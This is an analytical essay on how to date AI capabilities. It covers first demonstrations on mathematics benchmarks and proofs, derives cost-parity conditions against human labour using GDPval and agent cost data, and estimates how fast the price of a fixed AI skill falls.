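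For the official FrontierMath Erdős run, Epoch gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, Epoch metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had really cost $545 to $572. Astra had also solved problem 1 in this run, for $405, and Epoch struck that solution from the score. The same model therefore gives several different totals:

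| Budget rule | Conjectures solved | Problem numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to $200 | 0 | None |
| One attempt, up to $300 (official score) | 2 | 74, 126 |
| One attempt, up to $545 | 3 | 1, 74, 126 |
| All attempts, more than $220,000 in total | 5 | 1, 74, 126, 548, 571 |

The $200 row applies a lower limit after the fact. A model told that it had only $200 might have worked differently, and in other attempts Astra solved problem 74 for as little as $47.

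Epoch's tests provide no date for Problem 1 under the $300 rule, but without a limit the date is no later than 1 September 2026, when Epoch announced Astra's result. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

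Spending more did not always help. Epoch made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all of them failed. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate a cost of about $10,000 per solution at the official budget, since each attempt costs up to $300 and 3% succeed. Across all attempts, the figure is at least $44,000 per solved problem, although no single successful run cost more than $1,384. An analyst should record both the cost of the successful run and the total spent, including failed attempts.

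Some developers do not publish enough to calculate either figure. International Business Times reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens, the small units of text that models generate, but it gives no dollar cost. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the output would cost $1.3 million, and at $50 it would cost $6.5 million. Neither estimate includes input or work on other problems.

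OpenAI reported an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result for the October manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release figures for individual problems. The average also excludes computation spent on failures. If all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results.

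Even a published price can be ambiguous. According to the announcement of the ten August results, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find "solutions to these problems" cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison understood the company to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, so the total could be ten times as much. A missing or unclear price does not invalidate a first-demonstration date, but it leaves unclear how far the system was from cost parity on that date, so the entry should include the note "cost unknown."

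### Outside verification

Epoch checks each Lean proof with a program called Comparator, which runs separately from the AI agent. The program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, uses only standard axioms and passes when Lean rechecks it from the beginning. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom reviewed them.

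The First Proof project used human referees instead. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems and gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Referees can accept a sound proof that would be very hard to write in Lean, but their judgements are subjective and they have to repeat the work for every new system.

The answer key to a test with fixed answers may be wrong. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. A system that gives the right answer loses the point if the key is wrong, which makes the date too late, while a checker that accepts wrong answers makes it too early. After such a correction, an analyst should rescore the old runs before using them to date a capability.

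Verification can also lag well behind an announcement. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result to reporters on 8 September, and Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) objected that outsiders could not yet check it. The company then released a written proof and a Lean version. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but could learn little from it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

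This history offers several possible dates. OpenAI says it completed the proof and the Lean check on 6 September. It announced the result on 8 September, and outside experts gained confidence in it over the following weeks. The best practice is to mark a claim as provisional until outsiders confirm it, then date it to the day the system produced the result if reliable records show that day, or to the day of publication if they do not. Using the date of confirmation would make a capability seem to arrive later because referees were slow.

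The October manuscripts need separate entries because their status varies widely. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because of errors. The company revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. In late November, Infobae reported that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

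Among the best-known claims from OpenAI's model:

- Two manuscripts prove weaker versions of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof. The mathematician Alexander Dunn believes the manuscript with the weaker bound is correct, but kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, found no completed peer review of both as of 29 October.
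- Nobody had finished checking the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture by late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.
- OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, on 26 October, separately from the manuscripts. As of early November it was withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of physicists reviewed them, so the claim cannot yet support a date.

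A correct proof also does not show how the AI produced it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate the results. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of the amount of human help, the number of attempts and the cost.

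## Dating cost parity with human labour

The bookkeeping machine reached cost parity when the full cost of an acceptable set of accounts, with failed attempts and checking included, fell to the bookkeeper's $100. Four numbers decide whether a machine has reached parity:

- a, the machine's cost per attempt;
- v, the cost of checking an attempt;
- p, the chance that an attempt gives an acceptable result;
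- h, what a human charges for the same result.

### The parity condition

Suppose the buyer runs the machine again whenever an attempt fails. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the buyer needs 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt costs a + v, so an acceptable result costs (a + v)/p. This is no more than the human price when

a + v ≤ p·h.

Another buyer tries the machine once and gives any failure to a person. This buyer always pays a + v, and with probability 1 − p also pays h. Using the machine costs no more than going straight to the person when

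a + v + (1 − p)h ≤ h.

Subtracting (1 − p)h from both sides gives a + v ≤ p·h again. Either way, an attempt costs a + v and saves the buyer h with probability p.

A buyer can also make up to n attempts before turning to a person. If f = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, the average cost is

f·(a + v)/p + (1 − f)·h.

This is a weighted average of the retry cost and the human price, so the parity condition does not depend on n. Extra attempts increase the saving if the machine is past parity and the loss if it is not.

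Both derivations assume that the check catches every failure, that a failure does no harm beyond the wasted attempt, and that the human's work is always acceptable and needs no check. If the buyer also spends c checking the human's work, the condition becomes a + v ≤ p(h + c), which is easier for the machine to meet.

The retry version is also valid only if attempts are independent. A machine that always succeeds with half of a firm's clients and always fails with the other half has an average p of 0.5, but retrying will never complete the work for the second half. The try-once calculation still works with an average p, provided the jobs cost about the same, so it is safer to use with benchmark scores.

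Researchers have used similar formulas to compare AI models. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its success rate and compares the result with the estimated cost of a human expert. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) adds the cost of human checking and of a person taking over when the user gives up. It assumes that a human answer costs $1 and a check costs $0.10. At those prices, even a free model must give an acceptable answer at least 10% of the time to reach parity.

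### An example in which free computing is not enough

Suppose a person charges $200 for a job, the machine costs $20 per attempt, and half of its attempts are acceptable. The right-hand side of the condition, p·h, is then $100. The machine has reached parity if checking an attempt costs $50, which makes a + v $70, but not if checking costs $100, which makes a + v $120.

| Cost of an acceptable result | Check costs $50 | Check costs $100 |
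|---|---|---|
| Retry until one is acceptable | $140 | $240 |
| Try once, then pay the human | $170 | $220 |
| Retry, with free computing | $100 | $200 |
| Try once, with free computing | $150 | $200 |

With the $100 check, the machine would only match the human's cost even if computing were free. It would become cheaper only if it succeeded more often or someone found a cheaper way to check its work. An analyst who extends a trend in computing prices until it crosses the human wage can therefore predict cost parity that never happens.

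### Failures that nobody notices

If the check misses some failures, the buyer also has to count what they cost. Suppose the $50 check catches 90% of them, and each missed failure costs L in total. The machine fails on half of its attempts, so 45% of jobs go to the human and 5% end in a missed failure. The average cost with one attempt is

$20 + $50 + 0.45 × $200 + 0.05 × L = $160 + 0.05L.

The machine has reached parity if L, the loss from a missed mistake, is at most $800. If a missed mistake leads to a $5,000 tax penalty, the machine's average cost is $410, about twice the human price. People also make mistakes that nobody catches, so a fair comparison adds the same kind of loss to h, the human price.

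Better models may make this problem worse. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks, with the facts spread across thousands of emails, messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A quick check would catch the weaker models' failures more easily.

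Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, at over $31 per task. If a person would charge $4,000 for such a project, p·h is $120. That leaves at most $89 per attempt for checking, which buys less than two hours at $50 an hour. Meeting every criterion may be too strict a standard, since a human might miss some as well.

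### The machine's cost

A customer pays the list price, while a developer that uses its own model pays only the cost of running it. If that cost is below the list price, the developer reaches parity first. A provider can also sell below cost for a while to attract customers, and a later price rise could then end the parity those customers had reached.

List prices can change while the model stays the same. When GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale in July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed it at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By early September, OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* listed it at $4 and $20. The cost of a job with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would have fallen from $2.50 to $1.80. Subscriptions complicate the price further because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, subscribers can use that model within their existing allowance,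 so one more task costs them nothing until the allowance runs out.

The choice of model can change a by a factor of 100. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that, on a set of business-strategy tasks, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, but Fable 5 scored 12 points higher. The cheaper model does not necessarily reach parity first. For a $200 job, the extra $3.45 pays for itself if it raises p by about two percentage points. The analyst should calculate the cost ratio, (a + v)/(p·h), for each model that can do the work, and use the lowest.

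Setting up a system also costs money. *EULER* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents for mathematical discovery, leaves 552 hours of one-time development work out of its cost per task. At the paper's rate of $200 an hour for expert time, that work is worth $110,400. A buyer who paid that much to save $60 per result, as in the retry example with the $50 check, would need 1,840 results to break even.

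Whether to count fixed costs depends on the decision. A firm that already owns the system should use the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more task, while a firm deciding whether to build it should use the average cost over the tasks it expects to run. The same distinction applies to human labour. The cost of hiring and training a new employee belongs in an average cost, but not in the marginal cost of giving an existing employee another task.

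### The human's cost

Wages affect both sides of the parity condition, because people do the checking as well as the work. Let T be the hours a person needs for the job, t the hours needed to check one attempt, and w the hourly wage for both. Then h = wT and v = wt, and the condition becomes

a ≤ w(pT − t).

If the $200 job takes four hours at $50 an hour and a check takes one hour, then pT − t is one hour. A machine that costs $20 per attempt reaches parity wherever the wage is at least $20 an hour. In a country where the same work pays $10 an hour, it reaches parity only when the cost per attempt falls to $10. If a check takes two hours, pT − t is zero, and a machine that costs anything to run can't reach parity at any wage.

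Whether higher wages favour an AI system depends on what it is compared with. *EULER* estimated that its full system cost 1.03 times as much as a simpler AI method with expert time at $100 an hour, 1.12 times at $200 and 1.21 times at $400. But when the alternative is a person doing the whole job, higher wages favour the AI system.

If a buyer can send the work abroad, the relevant wage is the lowest at which an available worker will do it acceptably, but if the work needs a local licence or physical presence, it is the local wage. Either way, it should be the wage of a worker at the skill level in question, whether average or expert.

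Analysts often have to estimate the wage and the hours. *Cost-of-Pass* uses the pay and time that a test's creators recorded, if available. Where these are missing, it uses figures from similar studies, the market rate for tutors, or the time limit of a mathematics contest. A contest limit is the most time people may take and doesn't measure how long they need, so it is a weaker basis for a parity date.

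### Giving a range of dates

Because so many choices are defensible, the analyst should publish a range of dates. The safest way to set the range is to choose a central case and a few plausible alternatives before looking at the machine's prices, then calculate the date for each.

Suppose an attempt at the four-hour job costs $200 in January 2030 and the price halves every year, while p stays at 0.5. This rate of decline is invented, though Toby Ord and others have estimated real ones.

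| Hourly wage | Time to check | Highest machine cost at parity | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 hour | $100 | January 2031 |
| $50 | 1 hour | $50 | January 2032 |
| $25 | 1 hour | $25 | January 2033 |
| $50 | 1.5 hours | $25 | January 2033 |
| Any | 2 hours | $0 | Never |

If checks plausibly take between an hour and an hour and a half, the entry could read "January 2032, with a range from January 2031 to January 2033." If two hours is also plausible, the entry should add that parity may not arrive until the machine becomes more reliable, because averaging the dates would hide that possibility.

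### GDPval, a measured case

Patwardhan and colleagues measured most of the terms in the condition when they built GDPval. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck.

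For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Graders could still have recognised a model by its style.

To price the human work, Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the reported hours by the median US wage for each occupation. That gave the $361 average for a task, which took 404 minutes, and the $86 for a review, which took 109 minutes. For the models, they used the amounts invoiced. The table gives the human cost divided by the model cost, so a figure above 1 means the model is cheaper.

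| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Model cost only | One attempt, then human | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Before counting the cost of review and rework, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the professional. After including the cost of reviewing one attempt and having a human redo rejected work, the saving was about 15%. A run cost roughly 76 cents, so almost all of the expense was human time.

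GPT-4o would not have reached cost parity even if it had been free. An expert review costs $86 and a professional doing the task costs $361, so trying the model first is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 24% of the time, and GPT-4o succeeded half as often. A perfect, free model would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the professional if every output still needed an $86 expert review.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the professionals probably earned more than the median wage for their occupations. Correcting this would barely change the ratios, because doubling the wage doubles the cost of both the work and the review, and the model's cost is too small to matter.

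Later models won more often. OpenAI put the cost of a GPT-5.2 run at no more than 1% of the expert's price. At that upper limit, one attempt with a review and any necessary rework would cost about 54% of the human price if ties count as acceptable, and about 75% if only clear wins count.

In the newest comparison with human experts in its launch results, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Assuming the same 1% running cost and $86 review, GPT-5.5's work would cost about 40% of the human price, which is a large saving but far from a hundredfold one.

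For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead reported GDPval-AA, an adaptation by Artificial Analysis that ranks models against each other. These rankings can't supply p for the parity condition because they don't measure how often a model matches a person. They do indicate that a newer model can be worse at this work. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 rating points below GPT-5.6 Sol and observed that Astra took far fewer steps per task.

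### How far GDPval's cost figures can be trusted

The date of cost parity depends more on what counts as acceptable work than on the price of computing. Patwardhan and colleagues had graders reassess the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and the graders most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic." By the standard of a buyer who needs only usable work, GPT-5 succeeded at least 82% of the time. Trying it once and reviewing the result would then be about 2.4 times cheaper than using the professional, instead of 1.18 times.

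But the graders rated roughly 3% of those failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the cost figures exclude such errors. If GPT-5.5 loses 15.1% of comparisons and 3% of its losses are catastrophic, about one task in 220 ends in a catastrophic error. At $100,000 per error, the expected loss is about $450 per task, more than the professional's fee. A review that caught nine in ten would cut this to $45. A full comparison would also include the cost of catastrophic errors by human professionals, which GDPval does not measure.

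Task length also biases the figures in the models' favour. The models did best on tasks of less than two hours, so the work they saved was cheaper than average. The published ratios match a calculation from the average success rate and the average human price, which overstates the saving when models fail more often on expensive tasks. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they did not count any review of the human's own work, and that professionals would get faster at reviewing and better at correcting the instructions they give the model.

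The largest doubt is whether GDPval tasks resemble whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate an entire profession. Patwardhan and colleagues found some support for this themselves, since GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length. If a person has to gather the missing facts for the AI, the cost of using the AI should include that person's time.

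GDPx, a more recent test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, requires models to find the facts themselves. They work for up to eight hours in a simulated workplace, and one finance task involves about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A model that scores zero (p = 0) cannot reach cost parity at any price.

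GDPval supports a parity date only for self-contained digital tasks. If an expert checks every result and redoes the failures, OpenAI's models had reached parity by April 2025, when the company released o3 and o4-mini. If the model must also match or beat the professional in most comparisons, the date is December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. A reasonable entry is "April to December 2025, for self-contained tasks at US wages."

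A model that succeeds 29% of the time can save money when an expert filters its work, even though it has not shown expert-level performance on its own. The earlier date therefore does not mean that parity came before the first demonstration. Measuring the lag between the two dates requires using the same success rate and the same human help for both.

### Parity without access

Cost-competitive availability also requires access, and several OpenAI models in 2026 had a measured skill and a known or likely price before every customer could use them:

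- **GPT-5.5** was not yet available through the API, the service that lets other companies build the model into their own software, when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI explained that API use needed different safeguards and promised access "very soon."
- **GPT-5.6** went first to a limited group of partners. After general release in July, OpenAI still reserved its most sensitive cybersecurity abilities for users who had verified their identity, and was adding restrictions for high-risk organisations and countries.
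- **GPT-6 Astra** went to a limited set of organisations at first, with wider access to follow within days. OpenAI set the version on sale to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit that shows how an attacker could use a software flaw.

The model behind OpenAI's October mathematics manuscripts was a stricter case, since the company had not released it at all.

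Astra's availability depends on the task. A customer could use the released version to review code for security flaws. Astra also succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran that test without the public version's safeguards. If the model refuses a customer's request, p is zero for that customer, whatever the list price. The test can therefore support a first-demonstration date and perhaps a parity date for OpenAI, but not a date of cost-competitive availability for the public.

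Safeguards can also raise the cost of permitted work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Each interruption lowers p or adds human time, so a customer's cost ratio can be worse than the ratio measured in a test without safeguards.

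Because the total supply of computing is limited, a firm may be unable to buy as much access as it needs, even to an unrestricted model. An entry for cost-competitive availability should therefore name the buyer, the permitted task and the volume, for example "verified security firms, exploit testing, 1,000 jobs a month." If access widens in stages, each stage should have its own date.

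## Measuring the lag between the two dates

The parity lag is the time between the two dates, which was two years for the bookkeeping machine. But people usually want to know the lag while the machine is still too expensive, so they have to estimate it from how much more the first successful system cost than human labour and how fast the price of that skill is falling.

### The lag formula

Let R be the cost ratio at first demonstration, the AI's cost per acceptable result divided by the human's. Let d be the factor by which the price of that fixed level of skill falls each year. After t years the cost ratio is R/dᵗ. Parity arrives when this equals 1, so dᵗ = R and

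parity lag = log(R)/log(d).

The bookkeeping machine's price started at $10,000 and the human price was $100, so R is 100. The machine's price fell tenfold a year, which gives a lag of two years. If R is 1 or less, the lag is zero. If R is above 1 and the machine's price does not fall, it never reaches parity.

| Cost ratio at first demonstration | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
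| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

A mistake about R has a fairly small effect on the lag. If the first system cost twice as much as the analyst thought, the lag is about four months longer at d = 10 and seven or eight months longer at d = 3. A mistake about d matters more, since the lag at d = 3 is more than twice the lag at d = 10 for every value of R.

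### Checking costs that do not fall

The formula assumes that the whole cost of an acceptable result falls at the same rate. Computing gets cheaper, but the wage of the person who checks the work may not. Under the parity condition a + v ≤ p·h, only the machine's cost per attempt, a, follows the price of computing. If the cost of a check, v, stays the same, a has to fall all the way to p·h − v, and the lag becomes

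log(a₀/(p·h − v))/log(d),

where a₀ is the machine's cost per attempt at first demonstration. This has an answer only if v is less than p·h.

The table is based on the earlier $200 job, where half of the machine's attempts are acceptable and p·h is $100. Every row starts from a cost ratio of 100, and the price of computing falls tenfold a year.

| Cost of a check | Machine's first cost per attempt | Cost it must fall to | Lag |
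|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $100 | 2.0 years |
| $50 | $9,950 | $50 | 2.3 years |
| $90 | $9,910 | $10 | 3.0 years |
| $99 | $9,901 | $1 | 4.0 years |
| $100 | $9,900 | $0 | Never |

The simple formula works well when checking is cheap, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It is of little use for the professional tasks in GDPval, where human time made up almost all of the cost, so a further fall in computing prices would hardly change the date of cost parity.

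### What the first capable agents cost

R is hard to measure for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. METR's time horizons show that agents can complete longer and longer software tasks, but the headline figures do not include a price. Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data for *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) and learned that the total cost would be misleading. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it keeps spending after performance stops improving to make sure the model has reached its limit. The total is sometimes just enough to reach that plateau and sometimes many times more than the model needed.

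Ord, a philosopher, worked instead from a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending per task. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a human needs for that task. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a human two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

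He marked two points on each model's curve:

- At the **sweet spot**, the model's hourly cost is at its lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less additional task length than the one before.
- At the **saturation point**, the curve's slope on logarithmic axes has dropped to a tenth of its slope at the sweet spot. A 10% increase in spending then lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

Ord admits that the figure of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary. Even so, the saturation point is closer to what METR reports in its headline results, while the sweet spot is closer to what a careful buyer would use. Hourly costs at the two points differ greatly.

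| Worker | Hourly cost on easier terms | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| OpenAI's o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| xAI's Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |

On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the cost of reaching the longest horizons is rising faster than the horizons themselves. If so, practical use of AI agents will lag increasingly far behind METR's headline trend, because each new record will start further above the cost of human labour.

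Under the lag formula, his conclusion depends on how R changes from year to year. If R stays constant, the lag does too. If R is already above 1 and grows by a factor of g each year, the lag grows by log(g)/log(d) years each year. For example, if R triples every year and d is 10, a record set next year would have a lag almost six months longer than one set today.

Even Ord's highest figure implies a fairly short lag. o3 cost $350 an hour against $120 for human labour, a ratio of 2.9. It also failed half the time at that task length, so paying for two attempts per success would raise the ratio to 5.8. If checking were free, the lag would then be about nine months at d = 10 and 13 months at d = 5.

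Ord doubts the chart partly because METR did not have final prices for the OpenAI reasoning models and estimated them from the cost of o1, an earlier model. He suspects that the models cost several times less than METR estimated. If METR's price for o3 was three times too high, o3's hourly cost near the limit falls to about $117, just under the human's. A later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars supports his suspicion, because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

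Some models also did not submit their answers until the last available moment, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress. The chart included only a few models. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a later online discussion, Ord called his result "weak evidence of a noisy trend" and said it was hard to draw many conclusions from it.

The cost of failed attempts can affect the lag more than any of these corrections. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, reports that every model spent between 83% and 99% of its budget on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it did not. Its total spending came to $838 per solved task, about eight times the cost of the successful runs alone. At d = 10, leaving out the failures would make the lag 11 months too short. A buyer who could tell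 early that an attempt was failing would save much of that money, so the right cost per solved task lies between $101 and $838.

### Whether longer tasks explain the rising bills

An agent can cost more per task than its predecessor and still be just as cheap relative to human labour. Suppose one agent costs $5 to run on a task that takes an engineer one hour, and its successor costs $40 on a task that takes eight. At $120 an hour, the engineer would charge $120 for the first task and $960 for the second. Each agent costs about 4% of the human price, so neither has a parity lag.

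Ryan Greenblatt made this objection in February 2026 in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He argued that AI comes closer to being uneconomic only if its cost rises as a fraction of the human's cost for the same task. He expects each model's costs to grow roughly in line with a human's over a range of task lengths, beyond which extra spending helps very little. He thinks a better model mainly extends that range. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He invented his curves to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence for it.

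Greenblatt's distinction refutes arguments that rely on rising bills alone, but not Ord's, because Ord had already divided each cost by the human hours. An hourly cost of $60 against a human's $120 is the same as a cost ratio of one half. Greenblatt and Ord agree that this ratio is what to measure, but disagree about whether it is rising.

In the exchange that followed, Ord pointed out that some models do even better on short tasks than Greenblatt assumed, with time horizons that grow as roughly the fifth power of spending. But he noticed that sweet spots and saturation points can get more expensive per hour even when a new model beats an old one at every budget.

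Greenblatt replied that METR's curves do not show the best result possible at each budget (the Pareto frontier). METR gives an agent one large budget and then works out how it would have scored if stopped earlier. A person who has all day to write a report may have nothing written by noon, but would have handed in something if the deadline had been noon. GPT-5 similarly left part of its work until it had nearly used up its budget. Ord accepted the point.

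At small budgets, the chart gives only a lower bound on q(t, b), the best skill that a budget b can buy. The hourly costs that Ord read from it are therefore likely to be too high, by different amounts for different models. A proper test would set a separate limit for each run and tell the agent what it was.

Benchmarks that use the same questions every year offer another way to examine the dispute. Their tasks do not get longer, so the human cost per question stays about the same, and a rise in the price of a record score also raises the cost ratio. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) covers three such benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science; a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. The price of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending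 on the benchmark.

This favours Ord on the direction of R, though the samples include only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond went along with higher spending. On the other two, record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost, which is closer to Greenblatt's view.

A rising ratio also doesn't affect the lag until the ratio passes 1. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. No scientist would answer PhD-level questions at that rate, so the price could have been many times higher without creating a lag.

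### How fast the price of a fixed skill falls

Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that this leaves out other models that later reach the same level for less. Ord had allowed for some wait while costs came down, but Epoch argues that the wait is short because the price of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

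Developers can lower the price of a capability by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning (distillation), training models to reason more briefly, running each model more efficiently and buying better chips. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

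Epoch supports the trend with a comparison on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to get about the same score. Token use fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

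Later studies have produced very different estimates of d. The table gives each one with the lag it implies for a system that starts at 100 times the human price. The ranges in brackets come from the studies' confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Lag if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, rough trend | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 2.8 years (1.9 to 5.1) |
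| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME practice problems | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 1.9 years (1.4 to 2.8) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32) | 3.0 years (1.3 to never) |

To get these figures, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. The software estimate uses only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in cost. This limits its use in the dispute over agents, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

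They also found that prices fell much faster at high levels of skill. For the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, and for the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. For R = 100, those rates give lags of 1.3 and 8.7 years. An analyst should therefore take d from a skill level close to the one in question.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a later Epoch report, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found a faster average decline in cost. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 the cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in 1.8 years.

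Single comparisons can suggest a much faster fall in price. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes the report's example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched o3's 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 a question. The price of that score fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, or roughly 90-fold a year. The average is a safer guide because a writer can always pick a striking pair of models.

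The decline also seems to slow over time. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish press account of the report, states that it started at 66% a quarter and eased to 32% after two years. Those rates are equivalent to a fall by a factor of about 75 a year at first and about 5 a year later. A small gap may therefore close sooner than the average rate implies, while the last part of a large gap takes longer.

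### Why one price index falls so much more slowly

Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a far lower figure. His index compares AI models' list prices per token, adjusted for benchmark-measured capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of only 1.7. A hundredfold gap would take nine years to close at that rate.

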